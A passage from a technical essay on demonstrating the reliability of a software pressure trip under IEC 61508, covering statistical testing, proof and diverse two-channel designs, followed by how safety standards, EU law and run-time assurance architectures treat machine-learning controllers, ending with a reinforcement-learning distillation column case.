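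Annex D also has a calculation for how accurately a program places its trip point. When the trip depends on one variable, 100 tests spread evenly over the measuring range are enough to check the limit to within 1% of the range. Two variables require 10,000 tests, and by the same formula three require a million. PSHH-1 has one variable, so it is about as easy to test as a safety function can be.

### The conditions behind the numbers

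The formula holds only if the tests have the same distribution as real demands and are independent of one another, and if the testers notice every failure. Annex D lists these conditions and also requires more than 100 tests. Owners may pool experience from several sites only if every site ran the identical version on similar inputs and had an effective system for reporting failures.

A demand is a whole sequence of events, so a tester who steps the signal from 3 to 4 bar 2,400 times has only repeated one test. Realistic tests would vary how fast the pressure rises, how noisy the signal is and what else the PLC is doing. According to the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software, producing such tests may require software that simulates plant faults, and someone then has to validate the simulator.

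Independence fails in less obvious ways. If a counter in the PLC overflows after three months of running, no number of tests that each begin with a freshly started PLC will reveal it.

The condition about noticing failures depends on the "oracle", the person or program that decides whether each result was right. If the oracle takes its limit from a specification that mistakenly gives 37.5 bar, a program with the same wrong limit will pass every test.

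Despite these difficulties, the Task Force recommends statistical testing wherever practicable. It says that a PFD of 10⁻⁴ requires around 50,000 failure-free tests, which is close to the 46,000 given by the formula.

### Where testing runs out

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, give the example of an aircraft control computer with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, so testers running one copy would expect to wait 1.1 million years for a failure. With 10,000 copies running, they would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

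They then examine two ways to shorten the wait. The first is reliability growth modelling, in which testers record how the failure rate falls as they remove bugs, then extrapolate the trend. One program in an earlier experiment failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair but only 0.08% after its sixth. The extrapolated trend reaches the aircraft target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

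The other way to demonstrate reliability is to use N-version programming and assume that the versions fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in 10,000 hours, and two fail together once in 100,000 hours. Testers would probably see no joint failure in a year of testing. If they concluded that the versions were independent, they would estimate a system failure rate about 300 times too low. Knight and Leveson could detect dependence in their experiment because their programs failed often enough.

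Defenders of programmable trips can answer that a trip is a much easier case than an aircraft, and Butler and Finelli's calculations support them. They accept that testers can quantify the reliability of a very slow system if tests run much faster than real time. If inputs arrive once a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to even the aircraft target takes only 16 days. Butler and Finelli set such systems aside because they are not usually real-time, and warn that slow systems tend to need more time for each input.

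A demand on PSHH-1 occurs about once in ten years. With a PFD of 0.001, its program would fail on demand about once in 10,000 years, or roughly 10⁻⁸ per hour. Butler and Finelli would call that rate "ultrareliable", yet 4,600 tests can support it, provided each demand is a separate trial. A PLC also runs continuously between demands, so the tests have to cover faults that build up over time.

Testing can therefore support the software figures for SIL 1 and SIL 2 fairly easily, and those for SIL 3 with a good simulator. Testing for SIL 4 would take close to a year at one test a minute. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508-3 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at SIL 4, while IEC 61508-7 recognises that ultra-high reliability is difficult to demonstrate that way.

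Some requirements go far beyond SIL 4. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) mentions a proposed British reactor design whose protection system needed a PFD of 10⁻⁹ or better. By the same formula, that would take 4.6 billion tests, or nearly 9,000 years at one a minute. Faster computers can shorten the work, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that the main doubt then becomes whether the test equipment and the oracle can be trusted.

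### What a clean record and a good process add

The two researchers had set out the wider argument in an earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They ask what someone with no prior opinion should believe about a program that has run for a time t₀ without failing. Under their assumptions, the probability that it runs for a further time t without failing is

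t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A program that has run for ten years without failure has an even chance of running another ten without failure, but only a 10% chance of running another 90. Anyone who expects much better than that must have reasons beyond the operating record.

Past success with the same development process is one such reason, and safety PLC manufacturers rely on it heavily. Littlewood and Strigini use another simple rule to assess it. If n earlier projects all met their reliability target, the chance that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, which leaves an 8% chance that the new program will miss the target. The 11/12 figure is probably too high, because the new project may differ from the old ones and the company can seldom be sure that all ten met their targets.

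Process evidence has some value, as its defenders say. A good record gives the assessor a better starting point before testing begins, and the combined evidence is stronger than either part alone. Littlewood and Strigini find that the improvement is not dramatic for the very high targets in their paper. For a trip that needs a PFD of 0.001, the combined evidence has to support a much less demanding claim.

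In test data from a command and control system, nearly twelve times as much testing raised the estimated mean time to failure less than fourfold, because the bugs that show up often are found and fixed first. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and nobody can know in advance how serious it might be. A cautious tester who finds a bug in PSHH-1's program on test 2,000 should therefore fix it and restart the test count from zero.

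Littlewood and Strigini also reject replacing all software with hardware as a general solution, since equally complex hardware can just as easily contain hidden design faults. They concede that building a function in hardware may force designers to keep it simple.

People often cite the two researchers for the view that no software can have a PFD below 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. In 2011 they denied having set any such limit and said any limit depends on the system and the evidence people can collect about it.

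### Proof in place of tests

If a program is small, engineers can use mathematical proof as evidence of its reliability. If a proof shows that PSHH-1's program always cuts the solenoid's current when the pressure exceeds 3.75 bar, testers no longer need to estimate how often the program fails to do so.

In August 2024 IEC published IEC TS 61508-3-2, a specification for proof techniques. According to its introduction, software developed with the methods recommended in IEC 61508-3 can still fail while it runs. For example, a program might divide by zero or read past the end of a table. Proof techniques can rule out many of these failures, and under the specification, using them successfully increases the software's systematic capability.

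Engineers write the safety requirements in a formal language, then produce a design, the source code and the machine code that the processor runs. At each step, they try to prove that two of these descriptions agree on some property. For PSHH-1, one proof might show that the source code meets the requirement to trip within 500 milliseconds of a high reading, and another that the machine code does the same as the source code. IEC cautions that a proof that is possible in principle can still be too complex to write out in full and check.

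In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini raised two objections to relying on proof. The first was that a proof can contain errors, though they expected better techniques to reduce this problem greatly. The second, more basic objection was that a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may not match reality. A proof about PSHH-1's code will not reveal that a deposit has plugged the pipe to PT-2, or that the vessel needs a lower limit.

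They thought that proof might one day give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but in 1993 they knew of no problem that qualified. Comparing one reading with a fixed limit must be among the best candidates. But PSHH-1's few lines of ladder logic run on the PLC's far larger embedded software, and a proof of the ladder logic assumes that this software works.

By 2011 the tools had improved, but Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was recording how often "proved" properties turned out to be false. Without that record, an assessor can only guess how much weight to give a proof.

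### Do the graded techniques lower failure rates?

Safety software is usually rated by the development techniques used, which IEC 61508-3 lists in tables, rather than by statistical tests or proofs. Littlewood and Strigini called this reasonable in principle, but were astonished that the engineers who depend on the standard still had no agreed view of how reliable a program becomes when its developers follow the practices for a given SIL. They also saw little hard evidence that the practices improve the chances of success.

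Such evidence would be hard to get even if the techniques worked well. If 1,000 trips had SIL 2 programs that each failed on one demand in 1,000, and each trip faced one demand every ten years, the whole group would have one software failure per decade. A second group of 1,000 trips with SIL 3 programs that failed a tenth as often would have one per century. Telling the groups apart would take about a hundred years of complete records.

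The lack of evidence is therefore a poor reason to think the techniques fail. It does mean that, for software, the tenfold improvement in claimed reliability from one SIL to the next rests on engineering judgement.

Accident records provide a different kind of evidence. *Out of control* (2003), a booklet from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, examines incidents in which control systems failed. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives the percentage of 34 incidents attributed to each primary cause. The last column converts these percentages to numbers of incidents.

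| Primary cause | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

Coding mistakes fall under design and implementation, so flawless programming would have removed the primary cause of at most five of the 34 incidents. The largest group resulted from inadequate specification. Proofs and tests against a specification cannot catch errors in the specification itself, and using relays would not have helped either. Critics of software can fairly cite the seven incidents that followed later changes, because programs are easier to change than wiring.

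The study is too weak to support much more than this. With only 34 incidents, the true share of specification errors could be from about 30% to 60% even if the sample were random, and HSE chose its cases to illustrate lessons. Assigning each incident a single primary cause is also a matter of judgement.

The incidents are also old. All of them predate the publication of IEC 61508, because HSE left the analysis unchanged from the 1995 edition, although it considers the lessons still valid. The study's main limitation is that it counts failures without counting the systems that worked, so it can show where mistakes arose but not whether plants that followed graded techniques had fewer of them.

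### A complex channel backed by a simple one

Littlewood and Strigini also noticed a mismatch in how the standards use evidence about techniques. Reviews, restricted languages and proofs are all meant to leave no faults. If they succeed, the program's PFD is zero, and if they don't, its PFD could be almost anything. Evidence of good practice therefore helps estimate the probability that the program has no faults, but does little to show whether its PFD is 0.01 or 0.001.

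Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, make use of this. Their system has two channels. Channel A is conventionally engineered, presumably has faults and has an estimated PFD. Channel B is so simple, and its engineers have analysed it so thoroughly, that it may well be perfect. In the basic case, Littlewood and Rushby assume that either channel alone can bring the system to a safe state. The probability that both fail on a demand is then at most

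PFD of A × probability that B is imperfect.

The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. Whether B is imperfect was settled when its engineers finished it and does not depend on which demand arrives, so the probability that A fails can be multiplied by the probability that B is imperfect. The formula assumes the worst case, in which an imperfect B fails on every demand that A fails on.

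For V-1, channel A could be a program that predicts the pressure from several flows and temperatures so that it can trip early. Engineers have run it through 4,600 representative demands without a failure and take its PFD as 0.001. Channel B only compares the pressure with 3.75 bar. After studying a proof and the test results, an assessor puts the chance that B is perfect at 95%. The bound is

0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005,

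a risk reduction factor of 20,000. Demonstrating that figure by testing the pair as a whole would take 92,000 failure-free tests.

If B instead had a tested PFD of 0.05, the same multiplication would be invalid. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013) note that when two channels are both certain to be fallible, their failures will be dependent, as they were in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

The claim of 95% is fairly modest. By the (n + 1)/(n + 2) rule, 18 earlier programs of the same simple kind would justify it if all of them were perfect. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* looks at how experience with similar earlier systems can support such a figure. But nobody can observe perfection directly, and years of service without a failure are only indirect evidence of it.

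The bound covers only design faults in the two channels. Random failures in B's hardware require a separate calculation. If both channels act through ESDV-1, the valve's PFD of 0.006 dominates the result, so a plant that needs a risk reduction factor of 20,000 also needs more valves.

B's specification must also be right. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that both channels contain the same wrong limit and would miss every demand. That adds 0.001 to the bound of 0.00005, and the risk reduction factor falls from 20,000 to about 950.

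This is an example of a more general difficulty. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* distinguishes the true probability of failure, which nobody is likely to know, from the assessor's estimate based on the evidence. The multiplication is sound for the true values, but an assessor who learns that the specification was careless should have less confidence in both channels. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* identifies this dependence between the assessor's beliefs about the two numbers as the remaining problem.

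The result gives a numerical reason for the nuclear regulators' advice to consider a simple, non-computer-based system as the second of two. A relay with one contact is an obvious candidate for channel B because it is easy to test completely. A short program with a complete proof could also qualify if the processor and embedded software it runs on are equally trustworthy. Channel A can be as complex as its designers like, as long as they have sound evidence for its PFD.

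## How the standards treat AI

Engineers would now often use machine learning to predict the pressure in V-1 from several flows and temperatures. A training algorithm adjusts a model's parameters until its outputs fit recorded plant data, and nobody writes down the rule the finished model follows. The current editions of IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 contain very little about AI, and none of it is about this kind of model. Newer documents sort AI software into classes by how far engineers can verify it, and the third edition of IEC 61508 will refer to those classes.

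### The entry on fault correction

The software architecture table in IEC 61508-3:2010 lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" with a dash at SIL 1 and "not recommended" from SIL 2 to SIL 4. Several nearby rows also cover ways for a program to handle faults while it runs, such as repeating a failed operation or dropping less important tasks.

Part 7 of the standard, which explains the techniques, describes AI fault correction as software that forecasts and corrects faults during operation, using rules that can come directly from the specification. In PSHH-1, this could be a program that detects that PT-2 has frozen, estimates the pressure from other measurements and keeps operating. A conventional design would trip the plant or raise an alarm. A committee has good reason to prefer the conventional design, because testers would have to check every repair the AI program might make,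 and it would make those repairs when part of the system had already failed.

The entry therefore covers AI that repairs a safety system, and does not mention a trained model that makes the trip decision. Even for fault correction, a developer can still justify an exception to "not recommended".

Many readers have interpreted the entry much more broadly. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chipmaker Analog Devices, presents it as advice against any use of AI above SIL 1. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability* (2022) goes further and describes AI as previously forbidden in the industry it discusses, with examples that fall under IEC 61508.

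This reading is wrong about the text but nearly right in practice, because the rest of IEC 61508-3 assumes that people specify a program, design it, write it and test it against the specification. For example, the standard requires tests to exercise every branch of the code. The program that runs a small neural network is a short loop of multiplications and additions, and a single test can execute every line of it. The tester then has full code coverage but knows almost nothing about the network's behaviour, which depends on the values of its parameters (101 of them in a network with three inputs, 20 hidden units and one output). A developer who correctly points out that the AI entry is narrow still has to satisfy all the other tables, including at SIL 1.

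### The exclusion in IEC 61511

The process standard, IEC 61511-1:2003, has a firmer but even narrower rule. Clause 11.5.5.6 requires that a logic solver accepted for SIL 2 on the basis of prior use "does not use artificial intelligence nor dynamic reconfiguration". Dynamic reconfiguration means moving a system's tasks to other hardware after a failure. It directly follows AI fault correction in the IEC 61508-3 table, which is probably where the pair of terms comes from.

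This is a condition, so a plant cannot justify departing from it as it could from a recommendation. But it applies only to general-purpose PLCs on the prior-use route. It does not cover logic solvers that manufacturers have developed under IEC 61508, anything in the BPCS, or field devices. A gas detector with a small trained model in its firmware would therefore come under other clauses.

Whether the 2016 edition keeps that exact phrase makes little difference to a plant that follows it, because that edition ties prior-use evidence to the revision of the device. A model that keeps learning in service becomes a new revision each time its parameters change, so it can never build up a record of prior use. A frozen model could build one, but only from plants whose data resemble those of the plant where it would be used.

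### Technology classes

The first international document to deal with the subject at length is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), better known as TR 5469. SC 42, the two standards bodies' AI subcommittee, published it in January 2024. As a technical report, it gives information but sets no requirements for plants or suppliers. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is an identical edition.

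TR 5469 covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control, and AI tools that help engineers design safety functions. It gives several reasons why the usual methods are poorly suited to machine learning. There may be no specification in advance, testers can cover only a small part of the possible inputs, and operating conditions can drift from those in the training data. Training also favours common situations over rare ones. For example, a year of V-1 pressure readings at one per second gives about 31.5 million data points but, on average, only a tenth of one demand.

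The classification has two axes. The first is the technology class, which depends on how far existing methods can show that the software has the properties safety requires.

Engineers can develop and review class I software under existing functional safety standards. For class II, those standards are not enough on their own, but engineers can identify extra requirements and methods, such as additional verification, that make them sufficient. For class III, neither the existing standards nor any known extra methods are sufficient.

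Each component of an AI system has its own class. The C++ libraries that carry out a neural network's arithmetic can be class I because engineers can review them like any other code. The trained network that uses them is more likely to be class II or class III.

A class reflects the current state of engineering, so software can move from class III to class II when someone develops a good enough way to check it. The definitions contain no numerical boundary, so a developer and an assessor can disagree about whether a particular set of extra tests is good enough. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, calls it an open question how to verify and validate such subsystems in safety-critical applications.

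### Usage levels

The second axis is the usage level, which depends on what the AI does. The V-1 examples in the table are illustrations and do not come from TR 5469.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example on V-1 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions automatically | A model that can close ESDV-1 |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but cannot make its decisions | A model that checks PT-2 for drift |
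| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A tool that writes PSHH-1's ladder logic |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automatic decisions by the function | A tool that helps to develop a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, with a possible indirect effect on it | A model that adjusts PIC-1's set point |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it because of segregation and control of its behaviour | A model that predicts energy prices on an isolated computer |

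Level A2 includes diagnostics that differ greatly in importance. If the drift-checking model only gives technicians an extra hint, a fault it misses leaves PSHH-1 no worse than its calculated PFD. If the designer has counted the model's detections as diagnostic coverage, each missed fault raises the true PFD above the calculated one. A note in TR 5469 says that the evaluation can change for this reason, but the level stays the same.

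Level C includes AI that clearly adds risk reduction and whose failure is not critical to reaching an acceptable risk. AI that gives operators an early warning would qualify if the plant did not count that warning toward its required risk reduction.

The two axes combine as follows.

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, B1, B2, C | Existing risk reduction concepts can apply | An appropriate set of requirements | No suitable methods known in 2024 |
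| D | Existing concepts apply | Existing concepts apply | Existing concepts apply |

At every level except D, the AI may learn only during development. At level D it may also go on learning in service.

The middle column uses the same phrase, "appropriate set of requirements", for a model that can close ESDV-1 and for one that only adjusts a set point, so it doesn't show how their requirements differ. Users have to work out the set for each level from existing standards and from the risk factors, test methods and architectures that TR 5469 discusses. For software that cannot comply directly, TR 5469 divides the realisation of an AI system into three stages, and the developer chooses desired properties for each one.

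This table is not graded by SIL, unlike the tables of techniques in IEC 61508-3. A class II model at level A1 is in the same cell whether the trip needs a risk reduction factor of 20 or 2,000. The classes grade AI by whether engineers can check it, so they do not replace the SIL, which still has to come from the hazard. They also give no failure probability that a plant could enter in its LOPA.

### An early trip on V-1

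Suppose a supplier proposes a function that predicts the pressure in V-1 thirty seconds ahead and closes ESDV-1 if the prediction exceeds 3.75 bar. The function acts automatically inside the SIS, so its usage level is A1. Its class depends on how the supplier builds it.

In the simplest version, engineers use the gas laws to relate the pressure rise to the net inflow and the temperature, then estimate one constant from plant data. They can specify the formula, write it in a few lines and test it like any other program. TR 5469 notes that a known scientific relationship between inputs and outputs can make a model transparent and complete enough to show that it is compatible with the safety requirements. This version is arguably class I, and some engineers would not call it AI.

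In the next version, a small neural network uses the inflow, outflow and temperature. Nobody can derive its parameters from a specification, but because it has only three inputs, engineers can test it on the grid of a million points that follows from Annex D of IEC 61508-7. They can also calculate how far the output could change between neighbouring points and compare the results with the gas laws. If an assessor accepts these extra methods, the network is class II.

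The most ambitious version adds video of the equipment and sound recordings to the process data. Even a small grayscale image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, which is too many to cover with a grid, and no formula defines an acceptable image. The network is class III unless the supplier can show in some other way that it has the necessary properties, and the table includes no way to use a class III network in the trip.

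The ban on learning in service also has a drawback. If the supplier retrains the class II network, the plant has a modified safety program and needs new evidence. For a PFD of 0.001, monthly retraining would mean repeating three days of failure-free tests each time. That adds up to more than five weeks of rig time a year, not counting the time needed to check the new training data.

### A set point optimiser on V-1

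In the second example, PSHH-1 is unchanged. A model in the BPCS changes PIC-1's set point to increase production. It has learned that output rises with pressure, so it often holds V-1 at 3.6 bar, where a small disturbance is enough to raise the pressure to the trip limit of 3.75 bar.

This is level C, since TR 5469 gives as its example an AI technique that changes the demand rate on a safety system. The effect is easy to calculate. Suppose dangerous pressure rises now occur once every two years instead of once every ten. With the trip and the relief valve each failing on one demand in a hundred, the accident frequency becomes

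0.5 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00005 per year,

five times the company's original target, although PSHH-1 works exactly as well as before.

If the optimiser is a large network that nobody knows how to verify, it is class III, and the table lists no suitable methods for class III at level C. The plant could try to reach level D, where any class is acceptable and the model may keep learning. Separate logic solvers would provide the segregation, but something outside the AI, such as a fixed upper limit on the set point, would have to control the model's behaviour.

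Whether the plant may use the model therefore depends on the boundary between C and D, which TR 5469 does not define sharply. Any controller can affect the demand rate by failing, including a simple loop with no AI. Taken literally, the boundary would keep every AI controller out of level D. IEC 61511 is more permissive. It forbids no class of software in the BPCS and addresses unreliable control by limiting the failure rate and risk reduction that a plant may assume. A plant can therefore comply with the process standard while its controller is in an empty cell of the technical report.

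### The third edition of IEC 61508

The 2025 draft of the third edition uses the three classes to define where the standard applies. It calls them software technology classes and relates them to the term "artificial intelligence". The drafts of Part 1, on general requirements, and Part 3, on software, are inconsistent.

| Software technology class | Draft scope of Part 1 | Draft scope of Part 3 |
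|---|---|---|
| I | Applies | Applies |
| II | Applies together with the extra requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Applies, with no condition stated |
| III | Not included | Applies, with no condition stated |

In the draft of Part 1, IEC leaves class III software out of the list but adds that SILs can apply to the hardware that runs software of any class. This makes sense, because a processor wears out in the same way whatever program it runs, and engineers can measure its failure rate and diagnostics. But if a supplier advertises an AI module whose processor is suitable for SIL 2, a buyer might take this as a rating of the whole module. If the hardware fails on one demand in 10,000 and the model misses one demand in 50, the module's PFD is about 0.02, which is SIL 1 at best.

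The draft of Part 3 lists class I in one sub-item and classes II and III in another, both under the words "does apply". The notes to IEC's scope statement for Part 3 mention TR 5469 and TS 22440 only as sources of further detail.

Including class III would achieve very little. Software belongs to class III because engineers cannot develop and review it under the existing functional safety standards, so applying the software standard would impose requirements that it cannot meet. The foreword to IEC's draft of Part 3 also limits all AI content to references to outside guidance. The separate sub-item suggests that the drafters may have intended a different rule for classes II and III and lost it in editing. Part 1 is the better guide in any case, because Part 3 is for use only with Part 1.

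There are other signs of haste. The draft of Part 1 cites clauses 3.2.15 to 3.2.17 of Part 4 for the definitions of the classes, while Part 3 cites 3.2.14 to 3.2.16. In IEC's draft of Part 4, clause 3.2.17 defines a way of verifying the output of software tools, so Part 3 appears to have the right numbers.

IEC registered the final draft of Part 3 on 1 June 2026. The catalogue entries give no result for the final vote in November. IEC still lists the clarification on AI as the first technical change in Part 1. Its list for Part 3 no longer mentions AI, although the 2025 draft listed it as the first technical change. The committee may have settled the disagreement between the two parts by removing the classes from Part 3, but the change list alone is not enough to confirm that.

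Part 3 will also have an annex on "data driven systems". Its headings in the 2025 draft are about systems that users configure through parameters, such as one with only a few adjustable settings, and the tools for configuring them, not about machine learning.

The new edition of IEC 61508 will not change IEC 61511 by itself. Process plants will probably first encounter the classes when they buy devices that manufacturers have certified to the new edition.

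### What TS 22440 adds

The draft's rule for class II depends on ISO/IEC TS 22440, a series of three technical specifications that takes over the subject and title of TR 5469. Unlike a technical report, a technical specification can contain requirements, but it ranks below an international standard.

DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German project entry for Part 1, describes requirements for properties, risk factors, processes, methods and architectures. The requirements cover the same three uses of AI as the technical report, and developers are to apply them together with the relevant functional safety standard. Part 2 gives guidance on the same topics, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*. Part 3 gives examples and discusses in general terms how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system.

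TR 5469 came from the AI subcommittee, but according to the BSI proposal for Part 3, a joint working group is now writing the series. The group includes SC 65A, the subcommittee responsible for IEC 61508 and IEC 61511. SC 65A's involvement should make the new requirements easier to use alongside the old ones, since some of the same people have to maintain both.

The new IEC 61508 may appear before the requirements in TS 22440-1. ISO/IEC registered Part 1 as a project in May 2024 and closed the vote and comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 on 11 April 2026. A committee draft still needs further work before publication. If the new IEC 61508 does appear first, it will cover a supplier's class II model only in combination with a document that has not yet been published.

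### The railway standard

EN 50716, the European standard for railway software, covers AI more broadly than IEC 61508-3. Its architecture table has a row for "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning" that is not limited to fault correction. The standard makes no recommendation for or against these techniques at basic integrity, the level below SIL 1, and restricts their use in safety functions.

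The railway committee found that people misunderstood this row too. iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* reproduces part of a draft amendment from April 2026, which explains that the table covers the architecture of functions that run in service and does not directly apply to support tools or to the production of source code. A developer can therefore use a language model to draft test cases for a signalling program without going against the table's advice, but must still follow the rules for tools. For cloud-based tools whose models keep changing, the amendment calls for attention to recording versions and keeping results reproducible, for example with a local copy.

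The amendment neither adds technical requirements nor relaxes existing ones. It describes four problems with using AI in the running software, and the committee is not confident that existing techniques or those under development can solve them. The first three are ensuring that the training data are complete and accurate enough, verifying software whose structure developers cannot analyse, and confirming that the model has learned the right function. The fourth is adversarial attacks and the model's lack of causal reasoning.

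The first problem would be severe on V-1. The training data must cover enough cases that a situation outside them is unlikely to occur. Suppose engineers want 99% confidence that fewer than one demand in 1,000 is of a kind missing from the data. By the same formula as for testing, they would need about 4,600 new, representative demands, none of them unfamiliar. Nearly all of these would have to come from a simulator, which can produce only the kinds of event its developers thought of.

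The railway committee is more pessimistic than TR 5469, which allows for class II software inside a safety function. Both positions can still lead to the same conclusion about a particular model, because the railway text is mainly about software that nobody can analyse, and a network with three inputs and 101 parameters is much easier to examine than one that recognises obstacles in video.

### European law

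Standards cover how to build a safety component, and European product law also determines who has to check it. Under the Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, which applies from 20 January 2027, manufacturers can assess many kinds of machinery themselves. But if a safety component uses machine learning and has fully or partially self-evolving behaviour, an independent body has to assess it, even if the manufacturer has followed all the relevant standards. Software-based safety systems must also allow data on their safety-related decisions to be recorded, and the manufacturer or user must be able to keep that data for a year.

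The law provides a route to market for self-evolving components, but TR 5469 allows no learning in service inside a safety function. Assessors will therefore have little technical guidance for approving such components. It is also unclear whether "self-evolving" includes a model that learned during development and has been frozen since. If the term covers only models that keep learning in service, it would exclude most of the AI that a cautious supplier would put in a trip.

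V-1 comes under a different law, the Pressure Equipment Directive, which treats devices that shut equipment down on high pressure as safety accessories. An outside body must assess most of these. Under the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, AI is "high-risk" when it is a safety component of a product covered by certain laws, including this directive, and the product needs outside assessment. A supplier that sold an AI version of PSHH-1 as a safety accessory would therefore probably have to meet the Act's requirements on risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy.

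The Act's definition of a safety component, as adopted in 2024, also includes components whose failure endangers people or property, so it could cover an AI controller that performs no safety function under IEC 61511. A separate list classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. That list could cover a gas supplier's terminal but would not cover an ordinary chemical plant.

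In the 2024 text, the high-risk rules apply to the uses on that separate list from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Suppliers should therefore take their deadlines from the current consolidated text of the Act, not the 2024 version.

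## AI in the control layer behind a conventional trip

A supplier can avoid many of these problems by leaving PSHH-1 as it is and putting the AI in the BPCS. The LOPA for V-1 assumes that PIC-1 fails about once in ten years, and it does not depend on how PIC-1 calculates its output. A neural network could take over the control valve without invalidating the LOPA, as long as it caused dangerous pressure rises no more often than PIC-1 does.

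Engineers who think the process industry's model transfers well to AI usually have in mind an AI in the basic process control system (BPCS), with a separate trip that contains no AI. The AI is treated like any other BPCS software. Its owners may retrain it and use it to increase production without proving anything about its inner workings, but they claim little or no risk reduction for it, and never more than the usual factor of ten.

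The assumption about pressure rises is the weak point. A simple loop fails in a few ways that analysts can list, such as a stuck valve or a frozen transmitter. An AI that moves several valves at once can produce combinations that nobody listed, and may produce them more often.

### How the layers fit together

The *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021), from Japan's Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, describe the arrangement. A companion document, the *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021), has a diagram with three parallel paths, each with its own input.

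On V-1, the first path would be the AI, which reads the process data and chooses a set point or valve position. The second is an "external safety mechanism", a set of conventional rules that can overwrite the AI's output. One rule might block any set point above 3.2 bar, and another might limit how fast the valve can move. The third path is safety systems independent of the AI. Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency describes this independence as covering input, processing and output. PSHH-1 fits the description because it has its own transmitter, logic solver and valve.

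If the AI wrongly tries to raise the pressure, the rules should stop it at 3.2 bar. If they fail, an operator who hears the alarm can switch the AI off and return to PIC-1. The trip and the relief valve back up the operator, and only those two count in the LOPA. The rules normally run on the same controller as the AI and use the same transmitter, so they get little or no credit, like the vent logic programmed into PIC-1's controller.

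The guidelines also assign the AI itself one of four levels for avoiding risk (0, 0.1, 0.2 or 1). In one example, an AI that looks for early signs of trouble has level 0.1, and its developers don't have to collect data from abnormal operation. That is reasonable only if something else protects the plant during abnormal operation.

One plant owner told the council that the company would leave only non-critical equipment to AI, but that such equipment might not need maintenance in the first place. An independent trip offers a solution, because it lets an AI supported by modest evidence run critical equipment.

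### Simplex architecture and run-time assurance

Engineers in other fields have arrived at similar designs. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Lui Sha, 2001) describes the simplex architecture, in which a complex controller runs the system most of the time and a simple, well-understood controller stands by. Engineers work out the recoverable region, which is the set of states from which the simple controller can still keep the system safe. At every step, decision logic checks whether the complex controller's next command could take the system out of that region. If so, it hands control to the simple controller.

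Aviation engineers call the general approach run-time assurance. A well-known related system is the ground collision avoidance system on the F-16 fighter. It predicts the aircraft's path and, if a crash is imminent, rolls the wings level and pulls up before returning control to the pilot. It works regardless of why the pilot is flying at the ground, so the same principle applies if the pilot is an AI.

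The backup in these designs has to keep an aircraft flying, which is harder than closing a valve, which is all PSHH-1 has to do. But switching to a backup controller is much less disruptive than shutting down a plant, so engineers can make the switch happen early. V-1 could have both decision logic that returns control to PIC-1 at 3.4 bar and a trip that acts at 3.75 bar. The decision logic is only as good as the calculation of the recoverable region, which comes from a model of the plant. The trip's limit also depends on a model of the plant, but a much simpler one.

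### The distillation column at Yokkaichi

The best-documented industrial case is a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, that purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. The chemical company JSR owned the plant when the project began in 2020, and ENEOS Materials owns it now. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, operators had to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to hold the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Neither ordinary control loops nor more advanced model-based control had managed to automate the job.

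The automation company Yokogawa used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to a score for the results. The program learned on a simulator of the plant, and engineers then checked it against past and live data. For six months it only recommended actions, and operators typed the ones they accepted into the control system. After that, it moved the valves itself.

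Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials said "the AI model was never the only safety barrier." According to Yokogawa (2022), the existing interlocks and other safety functions stayed in place, and the two companies planned how to respond if the AI malfunctioned. Fixed rules limited what the AI could do, and operators could stop it at any time.

In early 2022 the AI ran the column for 35 days without a manual takeover or any off-specification product. The test then continued for about a year, through outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40°C. Yokogawa (2023) reports a 40% cut in steam use compared with manual control. After the test, ENEOS Materials adopted the system permanently. By 2026 it had run for more than four years, and the company attributes no problems to the model.

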